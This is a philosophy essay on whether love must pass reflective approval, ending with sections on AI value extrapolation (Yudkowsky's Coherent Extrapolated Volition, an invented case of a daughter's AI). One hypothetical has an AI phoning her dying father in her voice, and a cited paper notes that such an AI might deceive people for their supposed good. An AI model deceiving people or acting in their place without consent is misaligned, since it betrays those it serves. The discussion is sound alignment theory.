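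A consequentialist can use the same strategy. She might be disposed to give up close friendships altogether only if the world changed so much that having them could no longer be defended. Her friends would have little to fear from that disposition, but her standard would guide very few of her choices. Her commitments would settle whom to befriend, when to visit and whether to leave. Baker and Maguire observe that the higher the level at which the standard applies, the more of her life is governed by commitments that have their own authority.

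Their verdict on the third test is the least favourable. They accept that people need some distance from their commitments to criticise them, and that an egoist or a militant racist ought to change. But they describe a woman who works on American education policy and finds it fascinating. She calculates that she would do slightly more good as a hedge fund manager who gave most of her earnings to an education charity, although finance bores her. Another person's main hobby is chess, but he realises that taking up gardening instead would give passers-by more pleasure than his chess gives anyone. Baker and Maguire think that a theory that required these people to switch for such small gains would alienate them from themselves.

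Mason's strategy partly protects these two. If a person does more good when she can devote herself to her work without wondering whether to change careers, the disposition to do so might meet the standard even though her particular job does not. But even if a set of commitments did the most good, Baker and Maguire doubt that this would be the right justification for it.

They add that the problem would remain even if the policy expert thought hard about her life and sincerely accepted the consequentialist standard. They think she would just be more alienated, judged by a more attractive ideal of the self. Someone who trusts reflection will want them to explain how they can tell that their ideal is better, if careful thought led her to the other.

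### Caring about each person directly

On all these replies, a consequentialist's concern for her friend needs approval from a standard beyond her friend, namely the general good. Chappell avoids this requirement by treating the general good as a long list of particular people. *The Alienation Objection*, on the website utilitarianism.net, calls this the subsumption strategy, because a utilitarian's desire for the general good already includes a desire for her friend's good.

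The indirect reply can make affection look like a harmless mistake, tolerated for its good effects. On the subsumption strategy, direct concern for a friend is the right motive and not merely a useful one. The strategy also changes the condition objection, because the utilitarian's concern for her friend no longer depends on a favourable verdict, and her friend matters as much as before however bad the drought gets.

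How she treats her friend is a separate question, since the villagers matter just as much. Baker and Maguire consider a utilitarian who can give the same help to a friend or to a stranger. She helps her friend because she knows her better and is more confident that the help will work. She is thinking of her friend, and she even has a stronger motive to help her than to help the stranger. But by the same rule, she would help the stranger whenever she had slightly better evidence about what the stranger needed. Baker and Maguire think a friend could reasonably hope for more than this.

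*The Alienation Objection* argues that a utilitarian should ideally care about strangers as she does about her friends. People who find such impartiality cold tend to assume instead that she must care less about her friends. But people pay close attention to those they know and mostly ignore everyone else, and they are more likely to appreciate the value of what they attend to. So the way they care about their friends is probably nearer to what everyone deserves. On this view, a mother's mistake is failing to see that other children are worth loving as much as her daughter, not loving her daughter too much. Since nobody can give billions of strangers such close attention, she has to fall back on more impersonal concern for them.

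This makes impartiality much warmer, but it also makes favouritism a side effect of limited attention. Kapur thinks valuing a friend specially is part of what friendship is, and few people would be content to hear that they were special only because their friend lacked the attention to value others in the same way.

Chappell still accepts the indirect reply for hobbies. On this view, the chess player could forget about gardening while he plays, yet have no objection in principle to giving up chess.

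A defense of friendship probably also needs some of the indirect reply. Suppose a woman stays with a sick friend when a stranger across town needs her slightly more. To defend her choice, a utilitarian would have to say that people who stay in such cases make better friends and do more good over their lives, as Railton said of Juan.

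## Since 2004: whether reflection should have the last word

Even if Railton is right about Juan, and a love that depends on moral approval can still be full love, a romantic can ask why Juan's love had to pass a moral test at all. This authority objection would stand even if careful thinkers approved of every loving marriage.

In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that love does not first need to be justified by reason. Followers of Kant had already offered a more modest answer, in which morality still governs what people do but they need not think about it as they act.

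### Duty in the background

Many of Kant's readers take him to hold that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, which suggests he would admire Stocker's hospital visitor. Isserow describes two problems with this view. It has one feeling too few, because help that comes from compassion also seems to have moral worth. It also has one thought too many, because some acts seem worthy precisely because duty didn't motivate them.

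Barbara Herman gave duty a different role in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981). Course notes from Pomona College quote her as saying that with this motive you do what you want "only if the maxim of your action is judged morally satisfactory". A maxim is roughly what someone intends to do and why. Duty is then a "limiting condition" on your other motives. Suppose a woman takes soup to a sick friend because she is fond of him and he can't cook. Duty would affect what she does only if she were tempted, say, to steal the soup.

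Baron (1984), in *The Alleged Moral Repugnance of Acting from Duty*, agrees that the complaint about people like the hospital visitor has some merit. But she thinks it applies only to certain ways of acting from duty, and to character flaws that dutiful people needn't have. On this view, the visitor may just be a cold man who would be poor company whatever his motive. Baron also rejects the idea, then gaining support, that a perfectly moral person would have all the right desires and never think that she ought to do anything.

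Baron later described duty in the background as a limit that also prompts people to think about their conduct. *How Reason Causes Action* objects that prompting is what an ordinary, foreground motive does. The difference affects how much authority duty has over the woman with the soup. A limit that only rules out theft might not trouble her for years, but a motive that kept prompting her to ask whether she did enough for strangers could come up every time she visited her friend.

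The Kantian limit is easier to live with than Juan's condition. It depends on what the woman does and why, so a worse drought in a distant village doesn't automatically change whether she may visit her friend. But she may still act on her fondness only when duty permits it, even if it nearly always does, and the romantic wants to know why fondness should need permission.

### Asking permission in a calm hour

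Susan Wolf's "One Thought Too Many" (2012) argues that the husband in Williams's example has one thought too many even if he has it well before the emergency. Many readers think he only chose the wrong time to ask whether he may save his wife. On their view, he could have settled the question beforehand and then saved her without hesitating when the boat sank. Hare's "cool hour" suggests the same solution. Wolf's paper replies that someone who loves his wife need not want moral permission to save her at any time. If he does want it, he is treating his commitment to her as conditional on that permission.

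Imagine a couple watching a film about a shipwreck. She asks whether he would save her first, and he says yes, and that he concluded last year that this was morally permissible. His thinking hasn't delayed or spoiled a rescue, but she may still be hurt that he thought he needed to consider the question. A reply that only removes deliberation from the moment of action can't help him, since he deliberated long before any such moment. Callcut similarly takes Williams's main concern to be a tension between the ideals of love and of morality, which would remain no matter when a person deliberated.

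Wolf's argument may seem to allow a husband to do anything for his wife, and some philosophers come close to saying that he may. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore's view that the thought of his wife should be so important to the husband that it "simply drives everything else from his mind". It also quotes Raja Halwani's reply that this "sounds terrible". A husband with nothing else in his mind won't notice the child he is about to knock off a raft.

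Wolf doesn't need to go that far. Part of her case against making morality override everything else is that doing so would weaken morality's influence. According to a review of *The Variety of Values*, a collection of her essays, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks people will be less inclined to respect moral demands that leave them no freedom to live rewarding lives.

Suppose the only lifebelt is already on a stranger's child. A decent husband wouldn't take it, even to save his wife. But the sight of the frightened child can stop him without his first asking whether morality permits him to love his wife as he does. His love therefore has limits, and he never needed permission to love within them. A Kantian might say that this is all Herman meant. But Herman's agent is committed to acting only if her maxim passes the moral test, while Wolf's husband may never have wanted to test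 his.

The indirect reply can survive Wolf's argument, but the more fully its defenders accept Wolf's point, the less they can claim that the loving person himself lives by reflection. People can meet a reflective standard without wanting its approval, and Hare's critical thinkers might well prefer to bring up husbands who would find the question about the shipwreck odd. But unlike Juan, such a husband has made no commitment to change if his marriage fails the test.

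### Virtue as an alternative

Virtue ethics might seem to avoid these problems, which are easy to blame on theories based on duty or results. The version at issue here says that an act is right if a fully virtuous person would do it, and a virtuous person has traits like generosity, loyalty and love.

Simon Keller argued in *Virtue Ethics is Self-Effacing* (2007) that this doesn't help. *Virtue Ethics and Moral Theory* recounts his cases of Arthur, who acts out of generosity, and Christine, who works out what a virtuous person would do and then does it. Christine follows the theory exactly, but Arthur is more like the virtuous person. If Christine visited a friend in hospital, she would be no better company than Stocker's visitor. So virtue ethics also implies that people should not be moved by what, according to the theory, makes their acts right.

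Virtue ethicists can answer that the ideal person isn't meant to be anyone's motive. Martinez (2011) argues in *Is Virtue Ethics Self-Effacing?* that Keller and others have misunderstood the role that ideal agents and flourishing should play in the theory, and that virtue ethics can avoid the charge. On such a view, a generous person responds to her friend's need, and the theory describes what she is like. Woodcock sides with Keller. He thinks that any reply virtue ethicists can use to avoid or soften the problem is also available to their rivals. Consequentialists have been making a similar reply since Sidgwick.

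Keller calls a theory self-effacing if the considerations in its account of morality shouldn't always serve as motives. The blog post *Virtue Theory and Self-Effacement* (2006), which discusses a draft of Keller's, objects that any reasonably complete theory will discuss many things that nobody thinks should motivate people. This seems right. A theory might explain why humans form attachments, for example, but no one would want that explanation to be a mother's motive for hugging her daughter.

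Almost every theory has a gap between explaining a loving act and doing it, and that gap is not a flaw. The authority objection is about whether a person should defer to the explanation if it fails to support the act. Virtue ethicists face that question too. A woman may learn that the perfectly virtuous person would be less attached to her brother than she is, and wonder why that should matter to her.

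### Where reasons come from

In *The Sources of Normativity*, her Tanner Lectures of 1992, Christine Korsgaard begins from a difficulty about approving of dispositions. A rich man has died and left his money to medical research. His lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could destroy the later will without anyone knowing. Korsgaard argues that the lawyer should care what reflection tells her, because without reflection she would have no reasons at all.

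The lawyer hates injustice and would disapprove of herself. But she has read Hume, and believes people feel this way because unjust acts usually do harm, whereas this one would do good. She can be glad to have a disposition towards justice and still not count her present disapproval as a reason. Parfit had used cases like this to deny that acts inherit approval from dispositions. Korsgaard further concludes that if reflective approval gives a disposition its authority, then each impulse that comes from the disposition needs approval of its own. The lawyer shouldn't stop at usefulness either, because she can ask why that is a reason.

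Korsgaard thinks people face this problem because they can attend to their own desires. An animal acts on its desires, but a person can step back from hers and ask whether they give her a reason to act. The word "reason", she says, refers to "a kind of reflective success". Even someone who acts on every whim can't escape this problem, because she treats the desire of the moment as a reason and so acts on a principle.

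On a generous reading of Korsgaard, a mother who gets up when her baby cries at three in the morning doesn't have to approve of her impulse before acting on it. Requiring her to do so would bring back the interference objection. Korsgaard writes that the mind needs a reason in order to go forward "at least as long as it reflects", and the mother, who is half asleep, isn't reflecting. Korsgaard also says that people have reasons if their impulses can withstand scrutiny, which doesn't require anyone to carry it out. The reading is generous because elsewhere in the lectures she makes testing one's impulses the ordinary work of a moral agent. Even on this reading, the mother's reason depends on a test that she isn't applying, whereas the romantic thinks that the crying baby is reason enough.

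In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, his reply to Korsgaard, Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything at all. People notice many things about themselves that don't call for a decision. They can't decide whether to be mortal, for example, though they may have to decide how to feel about it. Nagel accepts that beliefs, acts and intentions present people with a choice. It is less clear whether love does. The mother can choose whether to get up, but when she notices how much she loves the baby, she may just be finding out a fact about herself.

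In *Some Mysteries of Love*, a lecture that anticipates much of his book, Frankfurt (2000) returns to the drowning wife and argues that even Williams gives the husband more thoughts than he needs. The husband doesn't need to think that it's his wife, because the "strictly correct number of thoughts for this man is zero". Frankfurt adds that the example should rest on love rather than marriage, since the man might detest his wife, and she might have tried several times to murder him. If he loves her, he already has a reason to save her, because taking her needs as reasons is part of loving her.

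Love, as Frankfurt defines it, is a disinterested concern for the good of someone or something in particular. It has more to do with what a person's will is committed to than with what he thinks or feels, and he can't stop loving at will. Frankfurt denies that love has to be a response to value. He says he loved his children before he knew much about them, and that they are precious to him because he loves them. He would reject the question of whether they are worthy of his love. He suspects that he would go on loving them even if they turned out ferociously wicked, though he might come to regret it.

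Frankfurt therefore reverses the order in which Korsgaard puts love and reasons. He thinks people reason about how to serve what they love, and that no argument could show that rationality requires them to love one thing rather than another. They can still criticise a love, but only by the standard of the other things they love. This gives the romantic the kind of check she wanted. If a father realises that his anxiety is making his son miserable, his love for his son gives him a reason to be less controlling.

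But Frankfurt offers little support to anyone who values impulse as such. He thinks passing feelings lack the authority that love has. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Reasons of Love* quotes him as saying that caring depends on people's capacity to have attitudes about their own attitudes. Caring about something is partly being committed to one's desire for it, as well as having the desire. This would give Nell's jokes at dinner no special standing. Frankfurt also says that it isn't arbitrary to accept a love that is coherent and "well-informed", and being informed is part of any reflective standard.

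He also has little to say against a man who is wholeheartedly devoted to something vicious and loves nothing that conflicts with it. Korsgaard hopes to do better, but she concedes that the need for a principle doesn't by itself lead to morality. A person might adopt the principle of serving her own interests, or of following each desire as it comes. The moral law binds her only if she thinks of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings, and Korsgaard gives a separate argument for that. If that argument fails, a man could reflect as much as Korsgaard asks and still endorse his vicious cause.

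### The way of the wanton

In his early work, Frankfurt used "wanton" for a creature that has desires but doesn't care which it acts on. In "The Way of the Wanton" (2008), David Velleman asks whether people might do well to become something like wantons, if they first learn to care which desires they act on.

In a draft of the essay quoted at length on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, Velleman starts with thirst. A thirsty man may lose himself in watching a waiter carry a jug of water, and only afterwards realise that he must be thirsty. He may also look for a drink while calmly aware of wanting one. Or he may attend so closely to his thirst that he has to tell himself to stop thinking about it and get a drink. Reflecting on thirst takes a motive of its own, and thirst doesn't especially prompt the thought "I am thirsty". So as the man attends more to his desire, he gets further from acting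 on it.

Frankfurt had held that people identify with a desire by endorsing it. Velleman thinks reflection distances people from the desire, and endorsement bridges that distance without removing it. He calls this a half measure, because people can remove the distance by becoming absorbed in what they are doing. He finds this ideal in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese Daoism, where a woodworker called Qing forgets about praise, payment and finally his own body before he starts to carve. Velleman compares it to the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, in which a demanding activity takes up all of a person's attention.

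On Velleman's account, a carver like Qing first learns to regulate himself by checking and correcting what he does, and later no longer needs to. He keeps the ability and can use it again if something goes wrong, unlike an animal or a small child, who never had it. *Flow and Wonder in the Zhuangist Ideal of Wandering* likewise holds that flow is inevitably interrupted, and that detached reflection is needed when a challenge breaks it. It associates these moments with wonder, a more welcome accompaniment to reflection than suspicion or guilt.

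Parts of family life do work like this. A short-tempered father may spend years counting to ten before he answers his children, and eventually no longer need to. If his daughter starts lying to him, he will again have to think about what he says. While things go well, reflection is more like a skill he can fall back on than a form of supervision or a condition on his affection.

The comparison has limits. Readers of the blog point out that the *Zhuangzi* also admires people who do nothing, or who get along by being useless, so skilled absorption may be only part of its ideal. A mother's delight in her newborn isn't a skill, and she didn't acquire it by correcting herself. A woodworker usually finds out at once when he has gone wrong, because the wood splits, but the father might not notice for years that he has stopped listening. The return of reflection therefore depends on a sensitivity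 that absorption could dull.

### Arguing against reflection

Defenders of reflection sometimes accuse the romantic of refuting herself. They argue that she gives reasons, considers objections and asks readers to think carefully about her view, so she already trusts reflection to judge it, even though she wants to take that role away from reflection.

The accusation of inconsistency is weaker than it seems. The romantic can use careful thought to find out where careful thought does badly, just as a court can examine a dispute and rule that it has no jurisdiction, without the ruling giving it jurisdiction. Wilson and Schooler did much the same when they ran experiments on the harm that analysing reasons can do. The accusation also has no force against a mother who has never argued for anything. If love needs no defence, a philosopher who defends it doesn't make her inconsistent.

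The defender might say that reflection is special because people can't question it without using it. Korsgaard finds this thought in Hume, who saw that someone who doubts the understanding can only use the understanding to answer the doubt. But Hume also applied the thought to the moral sense, which he believed approves of itself. A loving mother who considers her love while feeling it is usually glad of it, so if self-approval counts in favor of reflection, it also counts in favor of love.

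Still, the accusation works against romantics who claim that people in general should trust feeling over thought. That is a claim about what goes well in human lives, so they have to answer evidence about overprotective fathers and infatuated friends. They can't dismiss that evidence just because it comes from calm people.

### The judge who approves

The romantic has an argument of her own against the indirect reply. A father who lets his daughter stay out until midnight has still decided when she must come home, and she may resent this even if midnight suits her. Similarly, a reflective self that approves of spontaneity is still the judge, so its approval doesn't show that love is free of its judgment.

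This fairly describes Juan, who would act on an unfavourable verdict. But approving of something doesn't always mean permitting it. A critic who admires a song hasn't given the singer permission to sing it, and the song was good before the critic heard it. Someone who thinks calmly about parental love and concludes that it is good may simply have recognised its worth, as Lonnie's idealized self did with the clear liquids.

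The indirect reply can therefore treat reflection as evidence of love's worth rather than its source, which is enough to accommodate the romantic's claim about where that worth comes from. Her other claim, that reflection is unreliable, is best tested on cases where feeling and reflection conflict.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has helped Jim escape from slavery, which he was brought up to believe is theft. He thinks it over, decides to do what he thinks is right, and writes to Jim's owner. Then he remembers how kind Jim has been to him and tears up the letter. A defender of reflection can say that Huck reasoned from false beliefs, and that if he had been better informed, his reasoning would have agreed with his sympathy. That is true, but Huck didn't have that information when he had to decide, and his sympathy was the best evidence he had that his reasoning had gone wrong.

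Reflection can also correct feeling. Korsgaard, explaining a view of Williams's, discusses the old ideals of masculinity and femininity. People who came to doubt these ideals found them to be straitjackets that were "stunting everybody's growth", rather than false, and stopped talking in that way. Many people had lived by the ideals without examining them, and to a good number of them it must have felt like simply being themselves. If feeling always overruled reflection, they would have gone on living that way.

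Neither feeling nor reflection should always prevail, and it may be a mistake to look for a single final authority. Korsgaard attributes to Hume the view that people can challenge morality and self-interest, each from the standpoint of the other, but have no standpoint outside human nature from which to challenge both. Love and careful thought could check each other in a similar way. The father's love convinces him that a theory on which his son doesn't matter must contain a mistake, and thinking about his son's complaints convinces him that he has been smothering the boy.

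The defender of reflection can still give the answer that was open to Hare, that someone has to decide when reflection and feeling disagree. This is hard to deny once the question has come up. But a person who thinks about what to do can count a feeling as evidence against her own earlier conclusion, as Huck did, though he didn't put it that way. Her reflection then has the last word only in the sense that it came last. And on many days the question doesn't come up, because nothing has gone wrong and she is responding to an immediate need, such as a crying baby.

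## Since 2004: whether value extrapolation should target choices or dispositions

Someone designing a powerful AI to act on what people would want on reflection has to settle whether love or reflection should take priority, a question that a mother who hears her baby cry can leave open. The AI needs some account of what people would want before it can do anything for them. Working this out is called value extrapolation. The designer has to decide whether the AI should look for the choices that an improved version of a person would make, or for the dispositions that this improved version would want the person to have.

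### Fred and the diamond

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the best-known proposal, suggests that an AI should act on what humankind would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, but only where those wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, since the AI would first determine what people wanted it to become and might then replace the procedure. It may be a little unfair to read the essay closely, because he joked that it would be out of date within weeks, but later writers still start from it.

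Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. He gives four descriptions of what would go wrong if a helper simply handed over box A:

- Fred would be disappointed, and box B would have made him happier.
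- Fred would look back and wish he had chosen box B.
- Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong.
- If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

These describe a feeling, a later judgement, a present want and a choice Fred would have made if he had known more. All four favour box B, so the example doesn't show which of them defines a volition.

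Yudkowsky also lists things a helper might do. She could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into box A. She could also let Fred make his own mistake, so that he learns to choose more carefully. He ends up without the diamond only in this last case, which is meant to improve his dispositions.

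The rest of the essay doesn't settle whether extrapolation should target choices or dispositions. Yudkowsky imagines an informed Fred who "chooses" box B. Asked how extrapolation would work, he describes giving someone new knowledge and seeing what his opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. In another answer he starts with what humankind "wants" and corrects himself to "what we would decide". He thinks it would be acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of "want". So the target might be a want, an opinion or a decision. The phrase about the people we wished we were also brings in traits.

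### Fred's hatred and Huck's sympathy

Yudkowsky explains that phrase with a darker example. Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could see into Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would deepen even after he learned that no such beings exist. The AI works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the decision to kill Steve.

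In this example, Fred's wish to have a different character affects the result, but the result is still a judgment about a decision. Under a further clause in the proposal, Fred's volition should take into account only the desires and parts of his personality that he would want included. The AI therefore checks whether Fred wants a particular desire included before it works out what kind of AI fits his volition.

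Few people would object to leaving out Fred's hatred. But if the AI is going to remove some feelings and keep others, it needs a way to distinguish his hatred from a parent's love, which is harder than it looks. The AI learned a lot by imagining Fred with less hatred. If it imagined a mother with less love for her baby, it might find that she saw little reason to get up at three in the morning. That wouldn't show that getting up was a mistake, because many acts look pointless to someone who no longer has the feeling behind them.

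Hidden motives don't separate the two either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, describes someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. A printout of his emotions would show him how bitter he is towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind. But a man who visits his mother partly to outdo his brother could see a similar printout, feel embarrassed and keep visiting her.

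The remaining difference is that Fred wishes he didn't hate people, whereas most parents are glad to love their children. Yudkowsky accepts that the distinction has to come from people themselves. He considers the idea of building an AI that extrapolates compassion but not hatred, and replies that a human mind also produced the judgement that compassion is better. He would rather the AI extrapolate that judgement than have programmers guess which emotions are good.

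This protects love only when people approve of it. On the night he writes to Jim's owner, Huckleberry Finn thinks his sympathy for Jim is a weakness. If an AI asked him then whether he wanted that feeling included in his volition, he would probably say no, but he would say yes if he first learned what was wrong with what he had been taught about slavery. Whether the AI included his sympathy could therefore depend on whether he learned this before he was asked. Yudkowsky's wording about what Fred "would want" included suggests that the learning comes first, but he doesn't say so, and he allows the AI to try a different order of evaluation if the first one produces no coherent answer.

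Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) discusses the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. In one example, Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people assume that an idealized Harriet would have lost the first desire and kept the second. Carlsmith asks why the second should take priority, since both are desires. He also asks why what people want when they are calm should count for more than what they want in the heat of the moment.

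Arbital has the same problem. One of its proposed improvements to people is more self-control, and it acknowledges in a parenthesis that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. A designer who increases a person's self-control has probably already decided that the calm part should be in control.

### A daughter and her dying father

An invented case shows how much can depend on what an AI looks for. Irene's father is dying at home across the city. She is an overworked architect whose AI can arrange almost anything for her and tries to act on what she would want on reflection.

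The AI might predict what an idealized Irene, who knows a great deal about medicine and never panics, would choose if she were living Irene's life. She would hire the best nurse in the city and phone her father every evening, because she can tell from his voice how he is and always knows what to say. The real Irene is bad at talking on the phone, so copying this choice would give her father an excellent nurse but awkward calls.

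Next, the AI might ask which acts the idealized Irene would advise. She would take the actual Irene's limits into account, as the squash player's adviser did. She knows that Irene gets tired and snaps at her father if she sees him too often, and that he is most alert at weekends, so she recommends hiring the nurse and visiting on Sundays.

Or the question might be what sort of daughter the idealized Irene would want the actual Irene to be. Her father is frightened, and he sleeps better if he is sure she would come. After comparing different ways of being his daughter over these months, the idealized Irene would want her to be someone who drops everything when he calls.

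On Wednesday afternoon he rings, sounding upset. Irene is in a meeting with an important client. The AI can tell that he has lost his glasses.

| What the AI looks for | Usual arrangement | What happens on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| What the idealized Irene would choose in her place | A nurse, and a phone call every evening | The nurse looks for the glasses |
| Which acts she would advise | A nurse, and a visit every Sunday | The AI advises Irene to stay in her meeting |
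| Which disposition she would want Irene to have | A nurse, and a diary that is easy to clear | The AI puts the call through, and Irene goes |

The arrangements can also undermine one another. If the nurse is very good and always there, Irene's father may stop ringing his daughter. He would be well looked after, but Irene would have fewer occasions to be the kind of daughter her idealized self hoped she would be.

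Hare thought people need firm dispositions because they lack an archangel's time, information and self-control. Irene's AI can supply much of that information. Each time her father rang, she could ask it whether this was a real emergency, and go only if it was. If her habit of dropping everything only made up for a lack of information, she would no longer need it.

So an AI like this removes one of the main reasons for acting without deliberating. The remaining reason is that love may be one of the goods that even slight monitoring spoils. Irene's father might be hurt to learn that she checks with an AI before deciding whether to come, even if it never gives her bad advice. He wanted her to come without first asking whether the visit was worthwhile. But not every father would mind, and the experiments on jam, posters and envelopes don't show how many would.

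It would be worse if the AI did the loving things for her. Suppose it concludes that the idealized Irene would want her father to hear from her every day, so it starts calling him in her voice. It remembers all his stories and is never impatient, and he looks forward to the calls. An AI working from a list of acts could complete the whole list this way even if Irene herself hadn't spoken to him for a month.

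Irene's father needs clean dressings, but Irene doesn't have to be the one who changes them. On the calls, though, he wanted to talk to his daughter. She has lost something too, since she won't have these months with him again. An AI could help by taking over her drawings for the afternoon or booking the taxi, and leave the visit to her.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, points out that an AI following Yudkowsky's proposal would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorsed some well-meant deception. The paper instead proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that even idealized wishes can't override. These would rule out the faked calls from Irene to her father, but wouldn't stop the AI from ringing him openly as itself every day until he preferred it to her.

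Yudkowsky saw part of the problem. He wants to protect love, fun and even "juvenile mischief". He guesses that people would want the AI to help in emergencies but not to "do humanity's work on our behalf", and he suggests that it should set a few background rules and not optimize the details of anyone's life. But these are his predictions about what people would want. He deliberately keeps such rules out of the initial design, so Irene's visits are safe only if the extrapolation reaches the conclusions he predicts.

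The requirement that people's wishes agree might help. Arbital says that nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but that people might never agree about pizza toppings, in which case the AI should leave the toppings alone. People won't agree about Irene's Sundays either. They are more likely to agree that people should be able to look after their dying parents themselves. An AI that acted only on shared wishes might therefore protect the conditions in which people can love one another and let them decide about particular visits.

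Some researchers doubt that people's wishes would converge much. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and plans for many actors with different goals. An AI that works for Irene alone can't wait for the rest of humanity to agree, so its designer still has to decide what it should do when her father rings.

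### Is this a concession to the critics?

A critic of reflection could argue that Irene's case supports their view. Value extrapolation began with the idea that an informed person can correct an ignorant one. Fred made a mistake in asking for box A, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. By that test, Irene also made a mistake on Wednesday, because she would have stayed in her meeting if she had known about the glasses. An idealized Irene who judged her acts one at a time would reject this trip and probably a dozen others. To protect Irene's devotion, the AI has to let her do things that her better-informed self would advise against. The critic may conclude that we can approve of love on reflection only if we stop examining what loving people do.

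Philosophers who assess dispositions and acts separately can stop at saying that Irene's devotion is good and her trip was a mistake, but the AI also has to decide whether to put the call through.

The defender can answer that a disposition is one more thing to choose. The idealized Irene prefers a daughter who comes when her father calls to one who checks first, even after taking the wasted afternoons into account. Hare's critical thinkers chose principles in the same way. On this view, reflection still governs Irene's conduct, but it covers months of her life instead of one afternoon.

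Yudkowsky's four descriptions of Fred's mistake give the defender some support. Only the last, about what Fred would have chosen if he had known, clearly counts against Irene's trip. She may have been annoyed when she saw the glasses, but she doesn't wish she had ignored the call. She also got what she wanted, if that was to be there when her father rang. An AI that judged choices by regret would treat Fred's choice as a mistake and Irene's as fine.

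The defender can also reply that Yudkowsky wants the AI to ask what kind of AI the extrapolated Fred would want, rather than what to do on a particular Wednesday. The idealized Irene can answer that she wants one that puts her father's calls through. This single choice, made on reflection, protects a disposition. So an AI that looks for choices might respect dispositions anyway, provided it asks about the right choice.

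I find this mostly convincing as an answer to the charge that reflection has given up its authority, but the outcome still depends on where the designer starts. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable starting definitions could lead to different final ones, each satisfactory by its own standard. Suppose the AI begins with a model of Irene based on the choices she makes when she is calm and has time to think. Extrapolating from that model might lead to an AI that screens her father's calls, with nothing in the model to mark this as a mistake. So the designer has to build into the first version that people can care about being a certain kind of person. Otherwise the AI may never check whether Irene does.

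The idealized Irene would also want some limits, in case her father started ringing twenty times a day or she lost her job. The AI could reasonably speak up if she had stopped sleeping, since this, unlike one pointless taxi ride, would suggest that her devotion was going wrong.

The indirect reply doesn't answer the authority objection. The defender has shown that people can choose love after reflecting, but the romantic wanted to know why the choice should depend on reflection.

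### What the AI has to go on

An AI has to work from what the real Irene does and says, since it cannot consult an idealized version of her, and much recent work is about which parts of this evidence it should use. Developers often train AI systems on people's preferences, for example by asking which of two answers they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to treating such preferences as a substitute for values. It draws on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who in 2024 identified three assumptions behind the practice: that preferences represent human values well enough, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching an AI to preference data is a good way to make it safe.

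*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that values and preferences form a hierarchy, and that treating all feedback alike ignores whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Irene might be tired and click to approve an extra shift for the nurse, and the AI would have a clear record of that click. But it might have no record of her readiness to leave a meeting if her father rings, because he hasn't rung yet.

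People may also be unable to report what matters most to them. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), most human values are implicit, so people don't notice that they rely on them. For example, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. Even a careful interviewer who asked Midas about his values before his wish would have recorded only gold. Interviews are especially likely to miss unreflective dispositions, because people act on them without stating them.

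The AI could try to infer these values from behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives grounds for optimism by arguing that people's values have a rational structure. If a woman values being vaccinated against flu, an observer can infer that she values not having flu. This works well for means and ends. But if the AI treats Irene's trip as a means, it will look for what the trip achieved, and may order her father a second pair of glasses. To avoid this mistake, it would have to infer that being with him was at least part of the end.

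Another possibility is to help people reflect before asking what they prefer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does this through conversations with a language model. It says that people seldom have ready-made preferences in new situations and form them by reflecting, and it cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. But the students who gave reasons for choosing a poster also formed a preference by reflecting, and three weeks later they were less happy with their posters than those who had not given reasons. Asked how often she should see her father, Irene might settle on Sundays because they are easy to justify. She could give that answer every time and still be wrong about what she would be glad to have done.

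*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a test that suits Irene better, because it looks at a whole course of events. It asks how far a person still supports what happened when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end:

*J*<sub>refl</sub>(τ) = *D*<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>)

Here τ is the course of events, θ<sub>*T*</sub> is the person's preferences at time *T*, and *D*<sub>refl</sub> measures how far she endorses the events given those preferences. Irene would judge the whole period of her father's illness, including the wasted Wednesdays, and she could be glad of it without defending each trip.

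The answer depends on when the AI asks. A week after losing her client, Irene might wish she had stayed in the meeting, and a year after the funeral she might not remember what the meeting was about. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that its test depends on the date and mentions assessing endorsement over a longer window as an alternative. The difficulty is greater if the AI has spent that year changing Irene, because it has then helped to shape the person whose approval it seeks.

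### An AI that changes the daughter

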